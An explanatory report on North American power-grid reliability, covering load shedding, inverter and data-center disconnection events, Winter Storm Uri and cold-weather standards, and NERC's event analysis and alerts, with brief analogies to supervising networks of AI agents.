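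Even in simulations of the two large islands, a 25 percent deficit sent the frequency below 58 hertz in the 2019, 2021 and 2023 assessments. WECC also found in the 2023 study that only 25.6 percent of demand in the northern island was on load-shedding relays, less than either plan requires. Part of the gap may be seasonal, because northern utilities generally check their programs at the winter peak and the study used a summer case.

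WECC planned to correct the simulation first, then add relays, and finally raise the required percentages if the earlier phases failed. In the new assessment, the first simulations failed because voltage collapsed. Engineers then corrected the models and let some generators disconnect slightly later than others. Frequency stayed within limits in all 12 final simulations, but five still broke the limits on voltage relative to frequency. Anderst (2026) reported in *Under Frequency Load Shedding Work Group Update* that WECC closed the corrective plan in February without moving to the other two phases.

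The staggered losses are realistic because power plants rarely all fail at the same instant. But the new method allows up to two seconds between the first loss and the last, which is a long time when frequency can fall by 0.75 hertz a second. As a safeguard, the hardest test must still lower frequency enough to trigger the last block. The earlier failures came partly from poor models, but the physical program may not be ready. After the corrections, the WECC assessment still found too little demand on relays in the north, about 27 percent in the summer case against a target of nearly 30.

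The western version of the standard also did not require a corrective plan after a failed test. In *Notice of Ballot Pool Formation and Ballot for project WECC-0157*, Crane (2026) attributed this to an oversight when WECC's version was first written. WECC (2026) reported that every weighted vote in an April ballot favored adding the requirement.

### Restarting a dead grid

If load shedding fails, an island can lose all power, and restarting it is slow. Most large power plants need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. Operators therefore begin with units that can start without the grid, called black-start units, such as hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines. They use a black-start unit to energize a line to a larger plant, start that plant, and then reconnect customers in small groups.

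The groups must be small because the new island has very little inertia. If its generators total 500 MVA and have the same inertia constant of 4 seconds, connecting 50 megawatts of demand makes frequency fall at 0.75 hertz per second, the same rate that a 5,000-megawatt deficit caused in the larger region. Customers may also draw more power than before the blackout, because refrigerators and air conditioners all start at once.

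Operators then join the islands together. Before connecting two islands, they must match the frequency, voltage and timing of the alternating current on each side, or a surge could damage equipment and start another blackout. NERC's EOP-005 standard requires transmission operators to prepare restoration plans, and reliability coordinators review them.

### Protecting a line without losing the grid

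Engineers have to time backup relays carefully. If one acts before the relay nearest a short circuit, it disconnects healthy equipment. If it waits too long, the short circuit can destroy a transformer or bring down a line.

Relays helped spread the 2003 blackout by disconnecting heavily loaded lines as if they had short-circuited. To prevent this, NERC's PRC-023 standard generally requires engineers to set line relays so that they do not disconnect a line carrying up to 150 percent of its highest seasonal rating. The line may overheat if the heavy load continues, but operators get some time to reduce the flow.

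Load shedding must also disconnect customers before relays disconnect generators. NERC's curve for generators sits 0.2 hertz below the minimum frequency allowed in the simulations, and planners must model any large generator that would disconnect above that curve.

Some older generators in the Northeast cannot run at such low frequencies. For each one, a utility must arrange to disconnect extra customers whose demand roughly equals the generator's average output over the previous two years. In New England and New York, the generator's owner must arrange this with a utility. This gives the owner some responsibility for the effect of its settings, although it is still the utility's customers who lose power.

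### Solar plants that disconnected together

On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut fire in the mountains of Southern California caused 13 faults on 500-kilovolt lines. One fault cut solar output over a wide area by about 1,200 megawatts, according to *Recent Bulk Power System Disturbances Involving Solar PV* from the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid specialists. The line's protection had isolated the fault normally, so the solar plants did not need to stop.

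ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW of Solar* describes two causes of the loss. Some inverters stopped because they calculated frequency from a nearly instantaneous measurement and got a false reading during the fault. Others stopped because voltage had left the range of 90 to 110 percent of normal. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) lists 26 solar developments and 10 inverter manufacturers in its investigation, so the problem was not a defect in one company's product.

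An inverter can react within milliseconds, so it can protect itself quickly but can also respond quickly to a bad measurement. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) notes that some inverters reduce output, others pause, and others disconnect. A pause might last only moments, but if enough plants pause together, the grid has to replace the output of a large power station without warning.

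Similar losses kept occurring. pv magazine USA's *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed* (2022) recounts a fault at a West Texas power plant that cut solar output by 1,178 megawatts, some of it 200 miles away. NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* covers another widespread loss, in Utah in April 2023. When FERC ordered binding rules later that year, it could cite 12 NERC reports on how inverters behave in disturbances. NERC had understood the basic problem since its Blue Cut investigation, years before voters passed PRC-029-1.

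### Data centers and the third dip

The loss of about 1,500 megawatts of data-center demand in Virginia on July 10, 2024, had a similar cause. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces it to a failed lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from surges. The data centers were reacting to voltage dips, not to the spike that press accounts describe. Voltage rose only after they had left the grid.

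Many line faults are brief, so utilities program circuit breakers to close again automatically and test whether the fault has cleared. The breakers at each end of this line were programmed to try three times, with the attempts at the two ends slightly staggered. The damage was permanent, so the line faulted six times in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted less than 0.07 seconds and lowered voltage in the area to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

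Data centers use batteries to keep their computers running through such dips, and many battery systems return to grid power within moments. But some sites had controls that counted the dips. Three dips within a minute typically made the site switch to backup power and stay there until someone reconnected it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours.

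Most of the loss therefore came from the way the utility's attempts to restore the line interacted with the data centers' counters.

Frequency reached only 60.047 hertz, and operators lowered the high voltage by switching off capacitors, which raise voltage. A data center's owner can easily overlook the wider danger because, as Power Magazine points out, the data center's own event log doesn't show the grid's difficulties as a problem, since the computers keep running.

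A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, six days after FERC ordered NERC to write standards for data centers. A mechanical failure disconnected a line in Northern Virginia, and data centers using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. This drop in demand raised the voltage, which made sites using another 1,099 megawatts switch as well. The net drop was about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such loss in the history of PJM, the regional operator. Operators reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes. The second wave is more worrying than the first because it was a small cascade, caused by the first group's self-protection.

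### Ride-through rules

Ride-through rules specify which disturbances equipment must endure without disconnecting. They normally combine depth and duration, so equipment might have to stay connected for a fraction of a second during a severe voltage dip and for much longer during a mild one. Outside those limits, the owner may disconnect it to prevent damage. Manufacturers can then design for a definite condition, and planners know what to expect.

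PRC-024-3 defines a no-trip zone, a range of frequencies and durations in which a generator's protection must not disconnect it. PRC-029-1 sets ride-through requirements for inverter-based resources, for which PJM had approved voluntary guidelines in 2019. By 2026 NERC had completed most of its plan to reduce the risks from inverters, though the American Public Power Association reported that work on ride-through continued.

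A rule for data centers needs a somewhat different test. Their computers kept running through the 2024 dips, but the grid lost their demand. The rule would therefore have to cover how quickly a site returns to grid power after a dip and whether it may disconnect after several short dips in a row. If the rule covered only single dips, the counters could still disconnect every site that used them. It would also have to make sites return gradually, because 1,500 megawatts of demand coming back at once would cause a sudden power deficit.

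NERC's first standards for data centers will not set minimum ride-through requirements. In August 2026, PJM expected those in the second phase, in 2027. The first phase may give planners better information, but the behavior behind the 2024 and 2026 events will stay legal in the meantime.

### Conditions the rules depend on

A connected grid shares one frequency, so load-shedding relays owned by hundreds of companies can respond to the same shortage without communicating. But local readings of that frequency can be wrong, as with the coasting motors and the Blue Cut inverters.

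The rules also depend on planners knowing how equipment will behave. In the WECC assessment, only 10 of 1,964 switchable voltage-control devices in the southern island had a model of how they act during a disturbance. Load-shedding relays were sometimes missing from the simulation because someone had renamed the circuit they belonged to. The modeling standards that FERC approved in 2026 should help, since they require planners to compare their models with the grid's behavior at least every 24 months. The data centers' counters were a harder case because grid operators had not anticipated their effect.

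Finally, load shedding corrects only a shortage of power. It could not help in July 2024 or July 2026, when the grid suddenly had too much power. It can also make high voltage worse by leaving lines lightly loaded. Load shedding operated during the Iberian blackout of 2025 but did not stop it.

A network of AI agents would meet these conditions less often than a grid does, but some of the engineering could still carry over, such as testing different companies' automatic cut-offs together. Agents often retry failed requests, and one company's retries could trigger another company's cut-off, just as the reclosing line triggered the data centers' counters. Load shedding would be harder to copy. When a grid is short of power, disconnecting almost any customers helps. But removing an arbitrary group of agents would do little about a corrupted instruction that the rest had already received, and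 the group might include the agents checking for errors.

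## Winter Storm Uri and the gaps in jurisdiction

Automatic load shedding can keep a grid from collapsing, but it cannot replace power plants that have stopped working. In February 2021, extreme cold during Winter Storm Uri disabled so much generation in Texas that operators had to cut off customers for nearly three days. The storm also showed how much of the energy system lies outside the jurisdiction of FERC and NERC.

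### The night of February 15

On February 8, 2021, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, warned power companies to prepare for the coming cold. At 8 p.m. on February 14, demand reached 69,871 megawatts, a winter record, and more and more plants failed overnight. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) describes what happened next.

ERCOT declared an emergency at 12:15 a.m., which allowed it to call on customers who had agreed to use less power. Frequency began to fall below its normal range about three minutes later. At 1:20 a.m. ERCOT ordered utilities to disconnect 1,000 megawatts of demand, and then another 1,000, but plants kept failing and frequency kept falling.

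Grid frequency soon fell below a level that many generators can tolerate only briefly. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, relays would have disconnected about 17,000 megawatts of generation, which could have blacked out the entire Texas Interconnection. Frequency rose back above that level after more than four minutes, less than five minutes before the relays would have disconnected the generators.

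More plants failed during the day, and by 7 p.m. ERCOT had cut off 20,000 megawatts of demand. From the morning of February 15 to the early afternoon of February 17, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable, nearly half of the record winter demand. Utilities normally rotate outages so that no neighborhood stays dark for long. Rotating them was difficult during Uri, partly because utilities had to avoid the circuits reserved for automatic load shedding. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days.

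FERC and NERC put the death toll at at least 210, using a count from July 2021. Most of the deaths were connected to the outages, and the causes included hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. An article by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, republished by KeyFacts Energy, gives an estimate of more than 700 deaths. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the storm cost the Texas economy $80 billion to $130 billion.

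SPP and MISO, which operate neighboring grids, faced the same cold but cut off a combined 3,418 megawatts of demand at their worst points, and for hours instead of days. Both could import power from the east, where the weather was milder, and flows into MISO peaked at nearly 13,000 megawatts. ERCOT's links to other grids could carry only slightly more than 1,000 megawatts.

### Frozen plants and missing gas

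Across Texas and the neighboring states, 1,045 generating units shut down, lost output or failed to start, many of them more than once. Gas-fired units made up 58 percent of the total and wind farms 27 percent. Freezing equipment caused 44.2 percent of the failures and fuel problems 31.4 percent. Mechanical or electrical problems caused another 21 percent, and these also became more common as the temperature dropped.

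Many owners had overestimated how much cold their plants could withstand. In 81 percent of the failures caused by freezing, the air was warmer than the unit's stated design temperature.

Most of the fuel problems came from the natural gas system. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell to less than half of its January average. Some wells froze, some lost electricity, and companies closed others to prevent damage. Many gas-fired power plants also had no firm contract for fuel or pipeline space, so they had no guaranteed supply when gas ran short.

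The electricity cuts made the gas shortage worse, because some of the circuits that utilities disconnected supplied gas facilities that fueled power plants. The utilities' emergency plans had not fully accounted for this mutual dependence.

### What FERC can regulate in Texas

People often explain the blackout by saying that Texas keeps its grid outside federal regulation, which is largely true of its electricity market. FERC's authority over markets depends on interstate commerce, and ERCOT's grid lies within Texas and has only small links to other states. The state's utility commission therefore oversees most of what FERC oversees elsewhere.

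Section 215 applies in Texas as it does in the other 47 contiguous states, so Texas power plants must follow NERC's reliability standards. In February 2021 FERC already had the authority to enforce a winterization standard in Texas, but no such standard existed.

The Texas grid's isolation did matter physically. Larger links to other grids might have reduced the power cuts, but they would have had to reach well beyond the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which was also short of power.

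### Gas wells, local wires and new plants

The gaps in federal authority affect every state, and the largest involves natural gas. FERC regulates interstate pipelines, but *The Key to Electric Grid Reliability* finds that no entity has jurisdiction over the reliability of gas deliveries to power plants. NERC can penalize a power plant whose pipes freeze but has no authority over the well that supplies the plant. Freeze protection for gas equipment is still voluntary in most of North America.

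States regulate the local distribution of electricity. In January 2026, ice from Winter Storm Fern brought down trees and power lines in the South, and about one million people lost power. NERC could still describe the bulk-power system as resilient because the damage was to local lines, which are legally separate, though that distinction made little difference to households without heat.

The third gap is new capacity. Section 215 lets FERC and NERC require plants to withstand cold, but it does not let them make sure that there are enough plants. A shortage of plants was not the main problem in 2021, since Texas had far more capacity out of service than the 20,000 megawatts of demand it cut off. This gap may become more important because NERC expects peak winter demand in North America to rise by 245,000 megawatts over ten years, according to Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri*.

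### Ten years of voluntary advice

Texas had a similar failure in February 2011, when cold weather shut down power plants and gas facilities across the Southwest and operators had to cut off customers. FERC and NERC investigated and gave plant owners detailed recommendations for winter preparation. The regional entities repeated the advice at annual workshops. Cold weather threatened the grid again in 2014 and 2018, and Uri then caused more than four times as much unplanned loss of generation as the 2011 storm.

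Companies were free to ignore the advice, and some did. When Uri arrived, 26 generating units in ERCOT (7 percent) and 49 in SPP (15 percent) had no winterization plan. Most of the others had a plan, but many failed anyway, so a rule that required only a plan would not have been enough.

The report on the 2018 storm led to a standard, but NERC filed it only after Uri. FERC approved the standard in August 2021, ten years to the month after the report on the 2011 freeze. FERC could have ordered NERC to write one at any time in those ten years, so the delay was due to FERC's failure to use its authority.

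### From a plan to a temperature

The 2021 standard required generator owners to have cold-weather plans and train their staff. It also required grid operators to collect data on how plants would perform in the cold. NERC then wrote a more demanding standard, EOP-012, and filed it in October 2022.

Winter Storm Elliott struck that December, before FERC had acted on the filing. It knocked out 90,500 megawatts of generation at once across the Eastern Interconnection, and operators in the Southeast cut off 5,400 megawatts of demand. FERC approved EOP-012 in February 2023 but ordered changes because the standard was unclear about which units it covered and too open-ended about the time allowed for compliance. FERC ordered more changes to the second version, and the third took effect on October 1, 2025.

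EOP-012 is built around an "extreme cold weather temperature" for each generating unit. The owner takes the hourly temperatures at the site for every December, January and February since 2000 and finds the temperature T for which:

share of hours colder than T = 0.2%

A winter has about 2,160 hours, so the temperature should fall below T for an average of about 4.3 hours each winter (0.002 × 2,160). Those hours tend to cluster. During Elliott, Knoxville, Tennessee, was below its T for about 5 hours and then for another 20, nearly six times the winter average. A plant can therefore comply with the standard and still face colder weather than the standard requires it to withstand. Brad Burns of EPRI, an electricity research institute, advises owners to treat T as a minimum.

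The third version allows 24 months to repair existing freeze protection and 48 months to install new equipment. Units that start operating in or after October 2027 must be able to run at T from their first day. An owner can claim an exemption if no practical protection exists, but the regional entity must check the claim and review it every 36 months. FERC also had NERC remove ambiguous wording about cost from the exemption's definition. According to NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025), most exemptions are for wind and solar units, probably because of ice on blades and snow on panels.

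NERC also found a way to address part of the gas problem without regulating gas companies. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024) approved a requirement that electric companies identify the gas facilities most important to the grid and prioritize keeping their power on when cutting off customers. Electric companies have up to 30 months to comply with some parts. FERC could only encourage gas companies to cooperate.

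A standards body for AI agents would probably have similar gaps, since agents depend on cloud computing, payment systems and other services that have different regulators or none. It could copy NERC's approach by requiring its members to plan for the loss of those services and to check that their emergency shutdowns would not disable a service they need.

Improving information about gas has taken even longer. In May 2026, more than three years after Winter Storm Elliott, FERC required interstate pipelines to publish how much gas is scheduled for each power plant directly connected to them, and to identify the locations an emergency affects. Pipelines must comply by January 2027. FERC treated weatherizing gas equipment as outside the rule's scope.

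### The winter of 2026

Winter Storm Fern began on January 23, 2026, and the cold lasted into February. NERC's Jim Robb told Congress it was a "near-miss event" (*Testimony of James B. Robb*, 2026). Grid operators declared 26 energy emergencies, two of them at the highest level, but did not have to cut off any customers. For several days, New England's gas-fired plants all relied on liquefied natural gas, according to Power Magazine.

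In September, FERC and NERC published their *System Performance Review of the Winter 2026 Arctic Cold Period*. FERC said the loss of generation was comparable to January 2025, when another series of storms hit, and smaller than in earlier storms. Power Magazine gives figures for the three earlier events.

| Event | Area measured | Generation lost at peak (MW) | Demand cut by operators (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
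| Uri, February 2021 | Texas and South Central states | 61,305 | 23,418 |
| Elliott, December 2022 | Eastern Interconnection | 90,500 | 5,400 |
| January 2025 storms | Eastern and Texas Interconnections | 71,022 | 0 |
| Fern and Gianna, early 2026 | Much of the eastern and central US | Comparable to January 2025 | 0 |

Total failed generation is a poor measure of severity on its own. More generation failed in January 2025 than during Uri, but over a much larger area, so regions with power to spare could help the others. Comparing Elliott with the two later winters is fairer because the areas are more alike. Failed generation was about a fifth lower in January 2025 than during Elliott and, according to FERC, changed little in 2026.

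### How much the standards achieved

FERC and NERC credit the better results partly to the cold-weather standards and partly to earlier preparation, better coordination and emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy. The standards probably helped, but there are several reasons not to give them most of the credit.

One is that the current version of EOP-012 had been in force for less than four months when Fern arrived, and owners still had years to install new equipment. Some had probably acted early because they knew the rule was coming. But NERC found that forced outages in the winter of 2024–25, after the second version had taken effect, were consistent with historical performance.

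Texas offers better evidence that winterization works, though much of it supports the state's own rules rather than the federal ones. After Uri, Texas required plants and transmission companies to prepare for extreme weather, and ERCOT had made 4,079 inspections by October 2025. Outages at gas, coal, nuclear, hydroelectric and battery plants peaked above 30,000 megawatts during Uri. In three storms in 2024 and 2025, they stayed between about 8,000 and 10,000. The first of these storms was in January 2024, when federal rules required plans and training but EOP-012 had not yet taken effect. These figures don't adjust for how cold each storm was, so they probably overstate the effect of the inspections. During Fern, ERCOT declared no energy emergency and did not ask customers to conserve, according to its report *Winter Storm Fern* (2026).

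The gas system also did better, although NERC's standards do not apply to it. Gas production in the 48 contiguous states fell by at most about 13 percent during Fern, compared with 28 percent during Uri. The improvement, which may have come from milder weather at the wells, state rules or the companies' own efforts, also helped the power plants that burn the gas.

Robb testified that Fern was less cold than forecasters had first expected and that closed schools and businesses reduced demand. PJM made the same points in its review but also called Fern the region's worst sustained cold since the 1990s, according to Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026). New England had its coldest winter in 20 years, at 3.4°F below normal (ISO New England's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026)). Mild weather is therefore a weak explanation for the Northeast, and it explains the hours of highest demand better than the season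 as a whole.

Transfers between regions explain more of why a grid can lose generation without cutting off customers. In January 2025, PJM exported 7,650 megawatts during peak demand, according to Utility Dive. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, reports that transfers were again a key factor in 2026. A winterization standard can't provide the transmission lines or the neighboring region with spare power that transfers depend on.

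Sources disagree about how much the emergency orders helped. The Department of Energy issued 20 during Fern, and Robb said that PJM and other operators found the plants covered by the orders materially helpful. Grid Strategies' *Winter Storm Fern Shows the Value of Transmission and Diverse Generation* concludes that coal units the department had kept open past their closure dates provided minimal support. Both may be right, because some orders served other purposes, such as letting plants exceed the limits in their environmental permits.

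Gas plants were still a weak point in some places. Goggin (2026) told Congress that 25 percent of gas generation in SPP was out of service at peak demand during Fern, compared with 7 percent in MISO. These neighboring regions follow the same federal standards, so the difference suggests that local weather, fuel supply and plant design still matter a great deal.

Comparing each plant's outage rates at the same temperatures before and after it installed freeze protection would give a clearer answer. NERC could include this comparison in the reports on the standard that it must send to FERC every two years from October 2026 to October 2034. *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain* (Walton, 2026) reports that NERC considers most generators prepared for extreme cold this coming winter but still sees serious risks.

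## Event analysis, assessments and alerts

The cold-weather advice that many power companies ignored after 2011 came from an inquiry into one very large failure. NERC and the regional entities also study much smaller failures, including some in which no customer loses power. They publish lessons from these events, forecast shortages and send companies alerts about new dangers. Companies must report certain events and answer some alerts, but NERC cannot penalize them for ignoring the advice.

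### Which events count

After a serious disturbance, a company must notify NERC under standard EOP-004, and the Department of Energy has its own form. The deadline is 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Event Analysis & Reporting*. These notices are short because they only tell other organizations that something has happened.

NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Event Analysis Process* (2019) describes a separate, voluntary process for finding out why an event happened. The company involved proposes a category from 1 to 5, based on the event's effect on the grid. The table gives the main triggers in the version that took effect in January 2020.

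| Category | Loss of demand or generation | Accidental island | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A power station with three or more generators, 500–1,999 MW | 100–999 MW | A control center cannot properly monitor or control the grid for 30 minutes |
| 2 | 300 MW or more of firm demand, for over 15 minutes | 1,000–4,999 MW | Operators exceed a critical operating limit for longer than its maximum time |
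| 3 | 2,000 MW or more | 5,000–10,000 MW | Florida separates from the Eastern Interconnection |
| 4 | 5,001–9,999 MW | Over 10,000 MW | None |
| 5 | 10,000 MW or more | None | None |

The monitoring trigger in category 1 does not depend on megawatts. FirstEnergy's alarm failure in 2003 would probably have qualified even if no line had touched a tree. A body supervising AI agents could copy this trigger more easily than the others, because a company can lose track of its agents without any physical quantity changing.

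The 2020 list fits data centers poorly. It includes events in which inverters cut their output by 500 megawatts or more in response to a disturbance, as they did in the Blue Cut fire, but it has no such trigger for customers that disconnect themselves. The loss of 1,500 megawatts of demand in Virginia in 2024 fell short of category 3. It may not have met category 2 either, because NERC's 2026 alert on data centers does not count customers' own reductions as a loss of firm demand. NERC studied the event anyway, since its process lets it study any event that might hold a useful lesson.

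### From a report to a published lesson

In the West, a company sends WECC a draft of a brief report within 10 days of the event. WECC's staff complete their analysis and post the final version to a NERC database within 20 days. Events in category 3 or higher also require a longer report on the sequence of events, causes and corrective actions. A regional entity can also request one after a smaller event, and allow more time for a difficult investigation.

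At least three specialists then review the event separately and choose codes for its causes. They submit their codes before discussing them, which makes it harder for one person's opinion to sway the rest. The codes let analysts compare events at different companies. The Midwest Reliability Organization, another regional entity, uses the resulting trends to support changes to standards, according to its *Event Analysis*.

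If an event holds a lesson for other companies, the company where it happened drafts the lesson. NERC's staff and technical groups review the draft, and NERC then publishes it without the company's name. NERC's *Attributes of a Quality Lessons Learned* (2014), a draft guide, lists typical subjects such as common equipment failures, badly planned changes and relays that operate incorrectly. The published lesson normally omits details about the equipment's vendor unless the company has discussed them with the vendor. This protects the vendor from unfair blame, but it can stop other owners from learning that they have the same equipment.

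NERC published its findings on the Virginia event of July 2024 about six months later, in an incident review on January 8, 2025. It had set up a task force on large loads in August. The main technical lesson concerned the data centers' dip counters. NERC later cited the review when it asked planners to collect data on such controls and include them in their models.

In February 2025, a month after the review came out, a transmission fault led data centers in the Eastern Interconnection to cut 1,800 megawatts of demand. A month was too short for owners to change their equipment or for planners to rebuild their models, so this is weak evidence that they ignored the lesson. They would have had more time to act if the review had not taken six months to publish.

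### Where enforcement begins

Event analysis carries no penalties of its own, but it does not protect a company from enforcement. WECC's audit staff screen each final brief report for possible violations and, if necessary, do a compliance assessment with the company, which can lead to an ordinary enforcement case. Companies must still make any mandatory reports, and US companies that take part accept that government authorities can obtain their event reports on request.

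An auditor can use the facts in a brief report, but not the specialists' opinion of what caused the event. Each cause-code report carries a notice barring its use for compliance monitoring or enforcement, and WECC's event analysts do not share these reports with the staff who oversee compliance.

This limit seems sensible, because otherwise a company could shield a violation by describing it in a brief report. But companies know auditors will read those reports, so they have a reason to write cautiously. Companies that run AI agents would have the same worry. A supervisor could protect their engineers' candid explanations of a failure while keeping the agents' logs open to auditors.

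The separation matters less after the largest failures, when FERC and NERC can open a formal inquiry. Their investigation of the 2011 Southwest blackout led to both industry recommendations and penalties.

### Forecasting shortages

NERC publishes an assessment before each summer and winter, and a Long-Term Reliability Assessment that looks ten years ahead. Since NERC cannot order new power plants, these forecasts are one of its few ways to influence future capacity. Grid operators and planners supply the projections of demand and capacity, according to NERC's *2025–2026 Winter Reliability Assessment* (2025). NERC's staff, the regional entities and an industry subcommittee then evaluate them together.

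In the long-term assessment, NERC compares each area's supply with a traditional target of one day of shortage in ten years, as Moura and Hegerle (2026), in *Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, told FERC. The target can be written as:

L = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₃₆₅ ≤ 0.1

Each p is the chance that an area runs short of power on one day of the year, and L is the expected number of days with a shortage. If ten hot days each had a 2 percent chance of a shortage and the other days had none, L would be 0.2, twice the target. L counts a brief, small shortage the same as a severe one, so NERC also applies criteria for how much demand would go unserved.

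The 2025 edition found a risk of inadequate supply in 13 of 23 areas over the next decade, according to Texas RE's *Main Articles* (2026). Robb (2026) told Congress in March that demand was growing faster than supply. The short-term outlook was better. In the *Summer 2026 Assessment* (2026), FERC staff expected enough power in every area under normal conditions, but possible trouble in New England, the Northwest and the western part of the Texas grid under extreme conditions.

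### The 2026 State of Reliability report

NERC also reviews the previous year's performance in its annual State of Reliability report. In the 2026 edition, published on June 24, it concluded that the bulk-power system had stayed reliable in 2025 but had less margin for error.

The main warning concerned conventional power plants, whose forced outage rate, a measure of the capacity lost to unplanned failures, rose to 9.2 percent from a usual 7 to 8 percent. The energy that plants could not supply rose by 39.8 terawatt-hours for coal and 19.1 terawatt-hours for combined-cycle gas. Utility Dive quotes NERC's explanation that most large coal units are more than 40 years old and that neither type of plant was built to start and stop as often as many now do.

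The American Public Power Association reports that these plants performed better during the hardest winter week of 2025, and that NERC attributed the improvement partly to weatherization. Preparing for a known danger may therefore have helped that week, even though the plants became less dependable over the whole year.

NERC counted two occasions in 2025 when data centers cut more than 1,000 megawatts of demand at once, and many when they cut more than 100 megawatts. Battery storage grew about as fast as solar power and helped steady the grid's frequency. Overheating destroyed one 300-megawatt battery site during a routine test, but NERC did not consider such failures a significant concern for the grid as a whole.

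### What an alert obliges companies to do

When a danger cannot wait for a new standard, NERC can send companies an alert. ReliabilityFirst's *NERC Alert* describes three levels:

- Level 1, an Industry Advisory, gives information and needs no reply.
- Level 2, a Recommendation to Industry, recommends specific action and requires a reply.
- Level 3, an Essential Action, covers steps that NERC considers essential to reliability. It also requires a reply, and NERC's board must approve it first.

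NERC issued its first Level 3 alert in 2023, on cold weather, and followed it with one on inverters. The third, issued on May 4, 2026, was NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It asked grid companies to take seven actions:

1. Collect detailed data on data centers, including their backup power settings and the conditions under which they leave and rejoin the grid, and use the data in grid models.
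2. Study how much of this demand an area can carry before it becomes unstable, and what would happen if much of it disconnected together.
3. Repeat reliability studies when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
4. Test new sites before they enter service, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10 percent.
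5. Find out how sites respond to ordinary line faults, correct weaknesses on the grid side, and work with owners to keep sites connected.
6. Install devices that record how sites behave during disturbances.
7. Set up direct communication between control rooms and data centers.

The companies had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and answer 33 questions about their progress by August 3, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). The alert expressly states that they did not have to carry out its seven actions, and NERC could not penalize them for declining. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) nevertheless says that companies "must implement" the actions.

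The alert also went only to grid planners, owners and operators. Data centers had no registration category yet, so they did not even have to reply. Grid companies would have to get the settings from their customers, through connection agreements or by asking.

### Whether companies act on the warnings

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) gives five years of figures on serious events. The first column excludes weather, and the other two count only the power that operators deliberately cut during the most severe supply emergencies.

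| Year | Category 3 events | Hours with power cuts | Energy not supplied (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | 22 | 828.1 |
| 2021 | 0 | 71 | 1,015.5 |
| 2022 | 1 | 56.5 | 96.2 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Two large events in five years are too few to show whether their causes recur. The power cuts depend heavily on the weather, and Winter Storm Uri dominates the figures for 2021. Smaller events are more common, but companies report them voluntarily, so a rising count could mean worse performance or more honest reporting. A single event can also distort the trend. The highest quarterly score on the chart in WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* is mainly due to one category 3 event.

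Groups of similar events are more informative than single events, and in both recent cases, inverters and data centers, the same weakness kept recurring. Certrec's *NERC Level 3 Alert* counts ten major reports on inverter failures and several Level 2 alerts before NERC issued its Level 3 alert on inverters. Certrec sells compliance services, so it has an interest in stressing the problem, but FERC's count of NERC's reports was similar. NERC has also studied repeated losses of data-center demand since 2022. Inverters and data centers both spread quickly in those years, so the lessons may have prevented some failures even as the total rose.

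In a 2024 alert, NERC asked owners about their inverters, and many did not have up-to-date information on what their equipment could do, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Level 3 alert*. NERC sent a Level 2 alert on large loads in September 2025, with replies due in late January 2026, and found that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for dealing with data centers. NERC had published its review of the Virginia event a year before those replies were due, so companies had longer to write new procedures than the four months after the alert, which alone would have been a short time.

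NERC's alerts have been more useful for the evidence in the replies than for the instructions they gave. NERC's board cited the replies to the Level 2 alert when it approved the Level 3 alert (NERC, 2026). FERC then cited two incident reviews and the 2026 State of Reliability report when it ordered binding standards in July. Studying the failures without punishing anyone helped show that voluntary advice was not enough.

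The record loss of data-center demand in Northern Virginia that month came before replies to the Level 3 alert were due. A grid company could have complied fully with the alert without any data center changing its settings. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that PJM then began to consider its own ride-through requirements. Patel reports that in November PJM sent FERC a proposal on computational loads, separate from NERC's.

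## Threat sharing and the GridEx exercises

Event analysis deals mostly with accidents and can take months. A utility under attack needs help much sooner, and so do the companies the same attacker may target next. NERC therefore runs a division called the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which collects reports of cyber and physical threats and sends out warnings. Every two years the center holds GridEx, an exercise in which companies and governments practice responding to a simulated attack on the grid.

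### What members send and receive

NERC has operated the center since 1999. Michael Ball, the center's chief executive, told a congressional subcommittee that it serves more than 1,900 member and partner organizations (Ball 2025, *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure*). The members are utilities of all sizes that together account for more than 85 percent of the electricity meters in North America. The partners include 22 equipment manufacturers and security firms.

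General membership is free, so small utilities that could not pay a fee can join. Most similar centers in other industries charge for membership, according to *Revising Public-Private Collaboration to Protect U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2023) by CSC 2.0, a voluntary successor to a congressional commission on cybersecurity. NERC provides key funding for the center and raises most of its own budget from charges on the utilities that serve customers, so the industry pays for the basic service collectively.

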